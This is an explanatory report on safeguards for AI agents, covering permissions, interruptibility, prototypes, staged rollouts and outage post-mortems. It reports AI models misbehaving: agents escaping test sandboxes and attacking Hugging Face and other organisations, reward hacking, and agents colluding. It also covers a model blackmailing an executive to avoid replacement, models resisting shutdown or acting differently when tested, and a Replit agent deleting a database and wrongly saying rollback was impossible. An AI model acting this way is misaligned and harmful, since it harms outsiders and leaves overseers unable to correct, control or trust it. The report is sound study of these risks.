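The oldest method is to restrict permissions. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommended giving every program only the permissions its job requires, and denying access unless someone has explicitly granted it, which the paper called "fail-safe defaults". If an administrator forgets to grant access, a user can't open a file and complains. If the system allows access by default, a forgotten restriction leaves the file open to everyone, and perhaps nobody notices. An agent that summarises email needs permission to read messages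 but not to send or delete them. Such limits work without anyone detecting a danger, so among the safeguards for AI they come closest to the passive safeguards on trains. However, they also prevent the agent from doing useful things that nobody foresaw.

Fallbacks work only if the agent can't get round them. Anthropic tested models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate a system from the outside world. Most of the tasks could only be solved by leaving the sandbox. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios and Mythos 5 in 39%. In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

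When an agent does need to change things, developers can make the changes reversible. For example, the agent can draft an email instead of sending it, move a file to a recycle bin instead of erasing it, or work on a copy of a program. This takes extra storage and adds some delay. It also depends on somebody noticing the mistake while the old version still exists, and it doesn't help with a leaked password or a message that someone has already read.

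In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked. Replit then began separating test databases from live ones, so that an agent experimenting with a program would not touch real records. Lemkin could have lost his data for good if he had believed the agent, so users need a way to check and restore their data without relying on the agent.

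For steps that can't be undone, the agent can ask a person to confirm. Chow's rule explains why developers should save confirmation for these steps, since an irreversible error does more harm and so justifies the interruption. Prompting before every harmless step teaches people to click "yes" without reading. Even an attentive person may see only the agent's own description of its next action. A classifier can also check actions, and Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes one that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. Anthropic also says that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions, but this is a tendency observed in tests and doesn't cap the possible damage the way withholding a permission does.

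Limits on time and spending make stopping the default. An agent that spends $2 a minute under a $100 cap stops after 50 minutes, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. A permission that expires every hour unless a person renews it goes further, because the agent then stops if its supervisor falls asleep. These limits also interrupt agents that are working properly.

### Stopping an agent

Stopping an agent is not automatically safe, just as stopping was not automatically safe for Cruise's car. If an agent has moved half of a company's customer records to a new system, stopping it leaves the records split between two places. Database designers solve this with transactions, in which either all of a set of changes take effect or none do. An agent that books a flight with one company and a hotel with another has no such guarantee, so its developer has to save checkpoints and plan how to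 cancel each booking.

An agent that learns from experience may also learn from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, imagine a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or, for a larger reward, carry boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is caught outside in the rain, a person stops it and brings it indoors. Suppose carrying earns 10 and sorting earns 6. With half of its trips interrupted, carrying earns only 5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, which nobody intended. A robot could also learn to avoid the person or a stop button.

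Their solution treats an interruption as an action that the person forces on the agent, and asks that the agent should learn the same behaviour as if no interruptions would ever come. Whether it does depends on the learning method. Many methods keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow action $a$ in situation $s$, and after each step move the estimate towards a target. Two common targets are

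$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the new situation and $\gamma$ a factor that gives later rewards less weight. In Sarsa, $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is forced, so interruptions lower the agent's estimate of the value of going outside. Q-learning uses the best available next action, even if the agent was forced to take a different one. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent keeps exploring and some of its attempts run without interruption. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but they give a modified version that is.

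The proof covers what an agent learns from being interrupted, but not an agent that can work out from general knowledge that being switched off would keep it from finishing its task. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) examines when such an agent would have a reason to let someone switch it off. Suppose its planned action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If the agent first lets a person who can tell the two cases apart decide, the person blocks the bad action, so that case is worth 0 and the average rises to 8. An agent that is certain the action is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting. The result depends on the person judging well, and it means that overconfidence is a problem when an agent could be stopped, as well as when it answers questions.

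In tests published in 2025, some language models did not always accept being stopped, occasionally even when instructed to allow it.

This makes most AI fallbacks less dependable than a train's air brake, which needs no detector. A language model usually reaches its safe state only after a confidence estimate, a classifier or a person has detected a problem. The main exceptions are fixed limits on permissions, time and money. The model itself produces much of the evidence the detector relies on, such as its stated confidence, its answers and its account of its actions. It may also behave differently when it is being watched. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

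## What do prototypes reveal before release, and what do they miss?

Developers have to build a system and try it to find out how well a classifier detects danger or whether an agent stops when told to. A prototype lets them do this before the public depends on the system. How much they learn depends on which question the prototype was built to answer and how closely the test resembles real use.

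### Boehm's spiral model

In the 1970s many large software projects followed the waterfall method. The team wrote a complete specification, then designed, programmed and tested the product, ideally doing each step once. If the specification was wrong, the customer often found out at the end, when most of the money was gone. Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the American defence contractor TRW, proposed an alternative in 1986, and *A spiral model of software development and enhancement* (Boehm, 1988) presented it to a wider readership.

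In this model a project goes through the same cycle several times and spends more each time. In each cycle the team

- sets its objectives and lists the possible ways to meet them
- lists what could go wrong and investigates the largest risk, often with a prototype
- builds and checks the next version of the product
- reviews the results and decides whether to pay for another cycle

Boehm measured the size of a risk by its exposure, the probability of the bad outcome times the loss it would cause. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a telephone assistant that takes repeat prescriptions. There is a 30% chance that elderly customers can't use it, which would waste $2 million, and a 10% chance that the servers are too slow, which would cost $1 million. The exposures are $600,000 and $100,000, so the team should first find out about the customers. It doesn't need a working assistant for this. A colleague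 in the next room can answer the calls from a script, for perhaps $20,000. If this trial exposes the problem in 80% of the cases where it exists, and a redesign at that point costs $200,000, the expected saving is

$$0.3 \times 0.8 \times (\$2{,}000{,}000 - \$200{,}000) = \$432{,}000$$

The calculation covers only risks that somebody has listed. Boehm named reliance on people who are good at assessing risks as one of the spiral model's main difficulties. His evidence for the model was also limited. TRW used it to develop a set of programming tools, and projects that fully adopted the tools were at least 50% more productive than a cost model had predicted. This is better evidence for the tools than for the spiral model, because TRW had no second set built by the waterfall method for comparison.

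### Throwing the prototype away or keeping it

The colleague with the script is a throwaway prototype. Once the team has its answer, it builds the real product from scratch. Other prototypes grow into the product, which saves work and lets users comment as it improves, but early shortcuts can end up in the final version. A programmer may leave out the security checks because only ten people will try the first version. If those ten people like it, the company may start selling it without adding the checks.

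The prototype of a language model is usually an unfinished version of the model the developer intends to sell, and training may already have taught it a bad habit. Developers can't delete a habit from a model's billions of numbers the way a programmer deletes a faulty line of code, but they can return to a copy saved before the habit appeared. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026. While training Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, staff noticed that it wrote notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task. They discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier copy.

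Anthropic has also built a throwaway model to find out what reward hacking leads to. It trained an Opus-class model on 80 sets of tasks in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulated cybersecurity incidents, the resulting model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Such controlled comparisons are rare in this field, but this one covers only one cause of bad behaviour and doesn't measure how many incidents Anthropic's precautions prevent.

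### AI prototypes, from least to most realistic

Small-scale training runs can show whether a method of training is likely to work before the developer pays for the full run. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a curve to the errors of smaller models:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used in training, $L$ is the model's average error in predicting text, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are numbers fitted to the results. The curve, fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, accurately predicted GPT-4's error. Particular abilities were harder to predict. On one reasoning task, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A small training run may therefore not reveal a dangerous ability that appears only in the large model.

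Simulation shows what a system might do in a situation too rare or dangerous to create. In Anthropic's experiment, a second language model wrote the responses of the computers under attack, so no real computer was at risk. The result depends on how realistic the simulation is. If the second model responds in a way no real computer would, the model under test may detect this or be shown a weakness that doesn't exist.

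In a sandboxed test, the system runs real programs and uses real tools. Outside testers often take part because they try things the developer didn't think of. Such a test can show what a model is able to do, so testers often switch off the safeguards that would stop it. They learn less about what ordinary users will ask for.

In shadow mode, the system runs on live inputs and the developer records its outputs, but nobody acts on them. This measures how accurate the system is on the cases that actually arrive. Hospitals call this a silent trial. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer biomarker detection* (Campanella et al., 2025) describes a silent trial of a system that examines standard microscope slides of lung tumours for signs of a mutation in the gene EGFR. Knowing whether a tumour has the mutation helps doctors choose a drug. Hospitals often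 use a rapid laboratory test to find out, but the test consumes tissue that they also need for fuller genetic sequencing.

The researchers developed the system with 8,461 slides and then ran it silently on new patients' samples. Its area under the curve was 0.890, which means it would score a randomly chosen slide with the mutation higher than one without it 89% of the time. It had scored 0.847 in earlier internal tests, but those included tumours that had spread to other organs, while the silent trial covered only primary tumours. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the system works better in practice than in the laboratory. The researchers calculated that hospitals could do up to 43% fewer rapid tests without losing accuracy. No doctor had yet skipped a test on the system's advice, so the trial could not show how doctors would use it or whether patients would benefit.

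Shadow mode is also limited when the system's actions would change what happens next. If a self-driving system in shadow mode would have braked but the human driver didn't, the recording shows only what happened without braking, so the developer has to simulate what would have happened if the car had braked.

Public "research previews" show how people use a system and how they try to misuse it. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview in November 2022 to collect feedback. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023. At that scale, a fault in a preview reaches the public as it would in any other product.

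### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye and cause blindness, which early treatment often prevents. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Nurses in local clinics photographed patients' eyes, sent the pictures to a specialist, and could wait up to ten weeks for an answer. Google had developed software that could grade a photograph within minutes.

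Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program*, tested the software on 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand. It found 97% of the cases that needed a specialist, compared with 74% for the human graders. But the test included only photographs that were good enough to grade.

Beede and colleagues (2020) then studied the system's use in 11 Thai clinics, where they observed and interviewed nurses between November 2018 and August 2019. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that in the first six months, the software rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) without grading them. Pupils widen in the dark, which makes photographs clearer, but only two clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. In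 the others, nurses took photographs in ordinary rooms, and many came out blurred or with dark areas.

Refusing to grade a poor image is a use of Chow's reject option, but in these clinics the refusals burdened patients. The study's rules sent anyone with an ungradable image to a specialist, often at a hospital far away, and some patients had to miss a day's work to go. Nurses spent time retaking photographs and were frustrated when the software rejected a picture in which they could see no sign of disease. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they feared it would cause them needless trouble.

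Slow and unreliable internet connections were another problem. The software ran on remote servers, and in some clinics each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and nurses screened 100 patients that day instead of 200.

The researchers changed the procedure so that a specialist first reviewed each ungradable image with the patient's records, and not every patient with such an image had to travel. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) later reported on a larger study of 7,651 patients. The software was accurate in the field too: it found 91% of the sight-threatening cases, while specialists who reread the images found 85%. The prototype had revealed faults in the rooms, the network and the referral rule that tests on stored photographs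 could not have shown.

### Why a test can mislead

The stored Thai photographs made the software look more useful than it was at first. Test conditions can also make a product look worse. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked computer infrastructure during the kind of test that had led to the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. It is useful to know what a model might do without safeguards, but testers shouldn't treat that result as a forecast of what customers will see.

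A small number of test runs gives only a rough estimate of how often a model misbehaves. In a July 2026 cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted limits in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. The runs also came from a single evaluation, so even a precise rate would not transfer to other tasks.

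A language model may also recognise that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. They asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

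The same doubt affects the AISI test. Some of its tasks were faulty because the instructions prohibited using the network needed to solve them. Given such instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of 10 runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and AISI each studied the incident and found far less of this behaviour in newer models. Anthropic suggested in October that better training may have contributed, but AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. Both explanations fit the results, but only the first gives reason to expect the same caution after release.

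### When the test itself does harm

A test also exposes people to the system, and in 2026 several tests affected people who did not know about them. In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws. To see what the models could do, it ran them in a sandbox with fewer safeguards than its public models have. It assumed that the agents could not reach the open internet and that agents working on separate tasks could not communicate. Both assumptions were wrong, even though OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand.

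In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent exchanging messages with others and found cases of forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realize how significant these findings were, and the tests resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

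The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and login credentials. They also got into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. OpenAI discovered the activity through an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

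The agents were mostly trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Many agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, but they thought the grader would check more than it did, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for no gain in score. They had no safe state to fall back to when a task was impossible. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop.

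OpenAI also separated its sandboxes more strictly from the internet and from each other. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July test. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but the claim concerns the August version of the monitor and an incident the company had already studied closely. The evaluation organisation METR and the research group Redwood investigated independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July,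 a period that excludes the missed warnings in May.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. Anthropic assumed they had no internet access and told the models so, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models therefore mistook many of the real systems they found for part of the exercise, although one continued its attack after recognising that its target was real.

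In the most serious case, the model reached a database and obtained several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another case, malicious software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything.

The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If such runs occurred at random, someone who looked at 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of finding one. The review also missed some transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found a fourth incident in August, dating from January, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not warned of misbehaviour this serious. It has since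 added a deliberately faulty task that a model can't solve within the rules.

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and built a classifier that blocks an action if the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. It also gave outside testers new rules, under which they should work without internet access by default, verify this before every evaluation, check that each task is solvable, and write limits as instructions. If the connection turns out to be open, a model told "you do not have internet access" may treat whatever it reaches as simulated. The instruction "you should not access the internet" would still apply in that case.

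AISI had deliberately left the agents' internet access on, because a human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) says that the sandbox protected the institute's other systems and that none of the agents tried to break out of it. Outsiders had less protection. AISI had not told the models to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models became more capable.

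In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but said that several cases had come close to causing it. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. Testers at AISI now have to justify internet access each time, and the institute is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test.

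Google and Meta had similar incidents, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May. Meta's Muse broke into another company after a configuration error in a test by Irregular, which had also built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. Developers that hire the same tester can be affected by the same kind of mistake.

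Cutting off internet access makes a test safer for outsiders but less like real use. The missing connection may give the model another clue that it is being tested, which would make good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of how it will behave after release.

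## How does a gradual rollout detect a fault?

The first real users of a new version will do things that no test included. A gradual rollout can reveal the resulting faults if the developer checks whether these users fare worse than everyone else. Software engineers call the small share of users or machines that gets the new version first the canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas.

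### A canary release step by step

Suppose an online service runs on 10,000 machines and its engineers have written a new version of the program. They install it on 100 machines, which then handle about 1% of requests, and keep the old version on the rest as a control group. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a handbook chapter for engineers who run large services, lists three requirements for this method: a way to deploy the change to part of the service, a way to judge whether the change is good or bad, and a link between that judgement and the release process, so that a bad result stops the release.

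Engineers compare the new version with the old one while both are running. If 0.3% of requests fail on the new version and 0.1% fail on the old one, the new version is probably at fault. Comparing the new version with figures from before the release is often misleading. *Google SRE工作手册* (Beyer, Murphy and colleagues, 2020), the Chinese edition of Google's SRE workbook, gives the example of a Monday release, for which a before-and-after comparison sets a working day against a weekend. When the old version runs at the same time as a control, the day of the week and any network problems are the same for both versions.

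Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects the traffic of many websites, releases new software several times a day. According to its *Code Orange* (2025), each team decides beforehand which measurements will show whether its release has succeeded or failed, how the release will spread and what to do if it goes wrong. The new version first handles traffic from Cloudflare's employees, then from some free users, and then from growing percentages of customers worldwide. The system pauses between steps to collect measurements. If a step fails, the system automatically restores the previous version and can also alert an engineer.

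In an example from Beyer and colleagues, a new version fails 20% of the requests it receives, but the canary release sends it only 5% of all requests, so only 1% of the total fail.

The engineers still have to choose how large the canary should be, how long to wait and what to measure. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, describes a trade-off in each choice. A large canary represents the users better but exposes more of them to a bad version. A long wait gives better data but delays every release, including urgent security fixes. Extra measurements can catch more kinds of fault but bring more false alarms. If each of 50 independent measurements has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless release has a 39% chance of setting off at least one.

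### How many uses it takes to find a rare fault

Rare faults are much harder to find than a version that fails every fifth request. Let $p$ be the chance that a single use triggers the fault and $n$ the number of uses in the first stage. One use passes without the fault with probability $1-p$. If the uses are independent, all of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

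$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Take a fault that strikes once in 100,000 uses. A first stage of 10,000 uses has only a 9.5% chance of revealing it. For a 95% chance, the stage must be long enough that $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, gives

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

This comes to about 300,000 uses, with three harmful events on average. If the developer had released the version to everyone and the fault had gone unnoticed for 100 million uses, there would have been about 1,000 harmful events.

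The same equation shows that if nobody sees the fault in $n$ uses, then $p$ is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The confidence level means that if the true rate were higher than $3/n$, a stage of $n$ uses would pass without the fault less than 5% of the time.

This assumes that people notice every harm. A program that crashes leaves a record, but someone who takes the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice may never connect the two. In 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update because it flattered users too much, a fault that didn't cause a crash either. If people notice only a tenth of the harms, a fault that causes harm once in 100,000 uses produces a noticed harm once in a million. A 95% chance of detecting the fault then requires 3 million uses, which produce 30 harmful events, 27 of them unnoticed.

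| Uses in the first stage | Harmful events, on average | Chance of detection if people notice every harm | Chance of detection if people notice one harm in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000,000 | 30 | almost 100% | 95% |

In general, if people notice a share $d$ of the harms, a stage with a 95% chance of detecting the fault allows about $3/d$ harmful events. A rarer fault requires a longer stage but doesn't change this number. To reduce it, the developer has to notice a larger share of the harms or react faster. The table assumes that each stage runs to its planned end. A developer who stops at the first noticed harm can expect about one harmful event if people notice every harm, and about ten if they notice one in ten.

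The rule of three also explains why rollouts grow in several steps. Suppose the first stage covers $n$ uses, which is 1% of all the uses a version will ever have, and nobody sees a fault. The fault rate could still be as high as $3/n$, so the full release of $100n$ uses could bring up to about 300 harmful events, whatever the size of the service. If the next stage has only ten times as many uses as the first, the limit for that stage is about 30.

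A harm must also stand out from ordinary failures. Say that one request in 1,000 fails anyway, because of network trouble and the like, and that the new version adds one failure in 100,000 that looks just the same. Among $n$ requests there will be about $n/1000$ ordinary failures, and chance moves this number up or down by about $\sqrt{n/1000}$. If the engineers want the extra failures to be three times as large as this variation, they need

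$$\frac{n}{100{,}000} > 3\sqrt{\frac{n}{1000}}, \quad\text{which means}\quad n > 90 \text{ million}$$

By then the fault has caused harm 900 times, nearly as many as in the release without stages. Engineers therefore sort failures by type. If the new fault produces an error message that the old version never produces, one occurrence is enough to detect it, and 300,000 uses are again sufficient.

### What the calculation assumes

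The formula assumes that the uses in the first stage are a random sample of all later uses, each with the same chance $p$ of harm. It also assumes that waiting for a harm to occur is acceptable and that the developer can remedy it afterwards. Real releases differ from these assumptions in several ways.

A rollout stage can detect a harm only if it lasts longer than the harm takes to appear. If a program slowly uses up memory and crashes after two days, a one-hour stage will miss the fault, even on a million machines. Drug trials can likewise miss side effects that take years to develop.

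**Unrepresentative first users.** Companies often start with employees and free users because failures among these users do the company less harm, but they may use a product quite differently from a hospital or a bank. If a fault affects only a function that none of the first users use, $p$ is zero in the first stage, however long that stage lasts. Choosing the first users at random solves this, but it exposes some of the most important customers to the least tested version.

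The early stages of a rollout may include few attackers or none. If 100 of a service's ten million users would try to misuse it, a random 1% of users includes one of them on average, and there's a 37% chance that it includes none. Attackers may also wait until a system has enough users to be worth the effort. After one of them publishes a working method, the rate of misuse can jump from almost nothing to thousands of cases a day, so there's no fixed $p$ to estimate.

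**Some harms appear only at scale.** The queue for Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut would not have formed if the company had been running eight cars instead of 800. Similarly, a model that gives every investor the same advice may do no damage when it has 1,000 users but disturb a market when it has 100 million.

A gradual rollout usually finds a fault by letting it happen at least once. This is reasonable if the harm is a page that fails to load, but not if it is a disease outbreak. For such a harm, even a rate of one in a billion uses may be too high, and ruling out that rate would take three billion uses without an incident. The developer has to rely on other safeguards or look for milder warning signs, such as a model that begins to answer a dangerous question and then stops.

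A rollback can't recall messages a system has already sent, and a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) can't recall the copies people have downloaded. When weights are to be published, the first stage of a rollout can still provide information, but only if it comes before publication.

### Microsoft's measurements

Some of the most detailed figures on how well staged deployment works come from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which rents out virtual machines (simulated computers that run on Microsoft's hardware). *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that decides whether an update to Azure may continue. Azure's engineers carry out more than 300 rollouts a day. An update must first pass three environments, called Stage, Canary and Pilot. It then goes to a lightly used region, then to a busier one, and finally to the remaining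 regions in two halves.

A rise in faults isn't enough to identify the update that caused it, because many updates roll out at the same time. About 45% of Azure's clusters (groups of machines) receive several updates on the same day. Hardware also breaks by itself, so some faults have nothing to do with any update.

Gandalf first looks for unusual numbers of faults. It uses data from the past 30 days to predict how many faults of each type to expect, and flags any count more than four standard deviations from the prediction. The threshold has to be this high because the system tracks so many types. If it checked 2,000 types every hour and the counts followed a normal distribution, a threshold of two standard deviations would produce about 2,200 false alarms a day, compared with about three at four standard deviations.

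Gandalf then works out which update to blame. Each fault counts as a vote against every update that the machine received before the fault, and as a veto in favour of every update that it received afterwards. The system adds these up over all machines and gives each update a score:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i \log\frac{P_i - B + 1}{B + 1}$$

Here $P_i$ is the number of votes in period $i$ after the update, and $B$ is the number of vetoes from the 72 hours before it. The four periods are one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and all the time since the update. Their weights $w_i$ are 8, 4, 2 and 1, because the sooner a fault follows an update, the more likely the update caused it. If there were 40 faults within an hour of an update and none before, the first fraction is 41, which gives a high score. If there were also 20 such faults before the update, the fraction is 21/21, and its logarithm is zero. Gandalf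 also discards an update as a possible cause if fewer than 80% of the machines with the fault had received it in the period in question. In Microsoft's tests, this check on location raised precision, the share of alarms that were correct, by 77%.

The last step is to decide whether the damage is serious enough to stop the rollout, based on how many clusters, machines and customers it affects. A fast part of the system analyzes data from the hour before and the hour after each update, when most catastrophic faults appear, and decides within about five minutes. A slower part analyzes 30 days of data in about three hours to catch faults that take longer to appear. For example, one update to Azure's network software caused machines in the Canary environment to crash between 24 and 72 hours after they received it. Gandalf identified the right update although many others were under way on the same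 clusters.

Li and colleagues report that, over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures at an early stage in software on the machines that host customers. Its precision was 92.4%, so about one alarm in 13 was false. They also report a recall of 100%, which would normally mean that the system caught every real fault. They use it to mean that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so missed faults that caused smaller problems would not lower the figure.

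The other group of updates was to the services customers use to create and manage their virtual machines. Gandalf evaluated more than 1,200 regional rollouts of these, raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two faults. Its precision was therefore 37 out of 39, or 94.9%. Recall by the usual formula would also be 37 out of 39, but the paper reports 99.8%. That figure would fit the share of all 1,200 rollouts in which Gandalf missed nothing, which is a much easier standard because most rollouts contain no fault.

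Gandalf stopped 99.2% of the suspicious rollouts before they reached production (the regions that serve ordinary customers) and the rest early in production. This is good evidence that the stages gave it enough time to act on the faults it detected. The total excludes faults that nobody detected, so 99.2% isn't the share of all faults that Azure caught.

In one case, the stages also helped correct a human mistake. Gandalf stopped an update in the Canary environment because another component had begun to fail. The team responsible said from experience that the failures were unrelated to its update, and the release manager overrode the stop. Gandalf stopped the update again in Pilot for the same reason. This time the team investigated and found that its update had caused the failures. A correction was already in place by the time customers in the Pilot regions reported problems.

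All of this comes from the company that built Gandalf, and there was no comparison group of rollouts without it. Azure also tests updates before release and has simpler monitors on individual components, so the absence of large outages can't be credited to Gandalf alone. The paper reports that rollout times fell by more than half after teams adopted Gandalf, but it has no before-and-after comparison for outages. It is unknown how many of the 155 failures would have grown into outages.

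Other companies give rougher estimates. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report an estimate by the navigation service Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. At CloudKitchens, which rents out kitchens for food delivery, more than 80% of releases go through a canary, and Dauginis and Chen report significant gains in reliability in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*. Both claims are plausible, but a company that introduces canaries often improves its tests and monitoring at the same time, and can't easily separate the effects. A stronger test would be to assign changes at random to a staged or an immediate release and count the incidents in each group. Because releasing changes to everybody at once is risky, companies could more easily vary the length of the first stage at random.

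### Outages where a change bypassed the stages

After a large outage, companies often publish a post-mortem, an account of what went wrong and what they will change. Four post-mortems from 2024 and 2025 concern companies that already used staged deployment for their software.

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of the program went first to the company's own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the program also reads files that describe new methods of attack, and CrowdStrike sent these out without a staged rollout to protect customers quickly. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released such a file, and Windows computers that received it crashed.

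The file format had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how testing missed this mismatch. In the test files, and in four files sent to customers in March and April, the 21st field accepted any value, so the program never tried to read a 21st value. The file of 19 July required a particular value in that field, so the program tried to read one, went past the end of its list, and crashed Windows. The earlier months of uneventful use therefore provided no evidence about this fault to which the rule of three could be applied, because the condition that triggered it had never occurred.

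A canary would very probably have caught the fault, since the crash followed almost immediately. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that couldn't repair machines that had already crashed. On 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again. The company now sends each such file to a canary and then to larger and larger groups, waiting after each one, and customers can choose when and where to receive it. It also added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list.

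Before the Google Cloud outage of June 2025, Google had added new code to the system that checks whether customers' requests stay within their quotas, and released it region by region. The rollout did not expose the fault because the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout (Google's post-mortem, quoted in ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*). On 12 June, somebody made such a change, and it contained blank fields. The policy data reached every region worldwide within seconds and made the quota system crash repeatedly (extracts in Willison, 2025).

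Google deployed the code in stages, but not the data that triggered the fault. It said the code lacked proper error handling and a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on a new function separately from installing it. Google uses these flags to activate a function one region at a time, starting with internal projects. In the copy of its account posted by Ventrata, Google wrote that with a flag it would have caught the fault before customers were affected.

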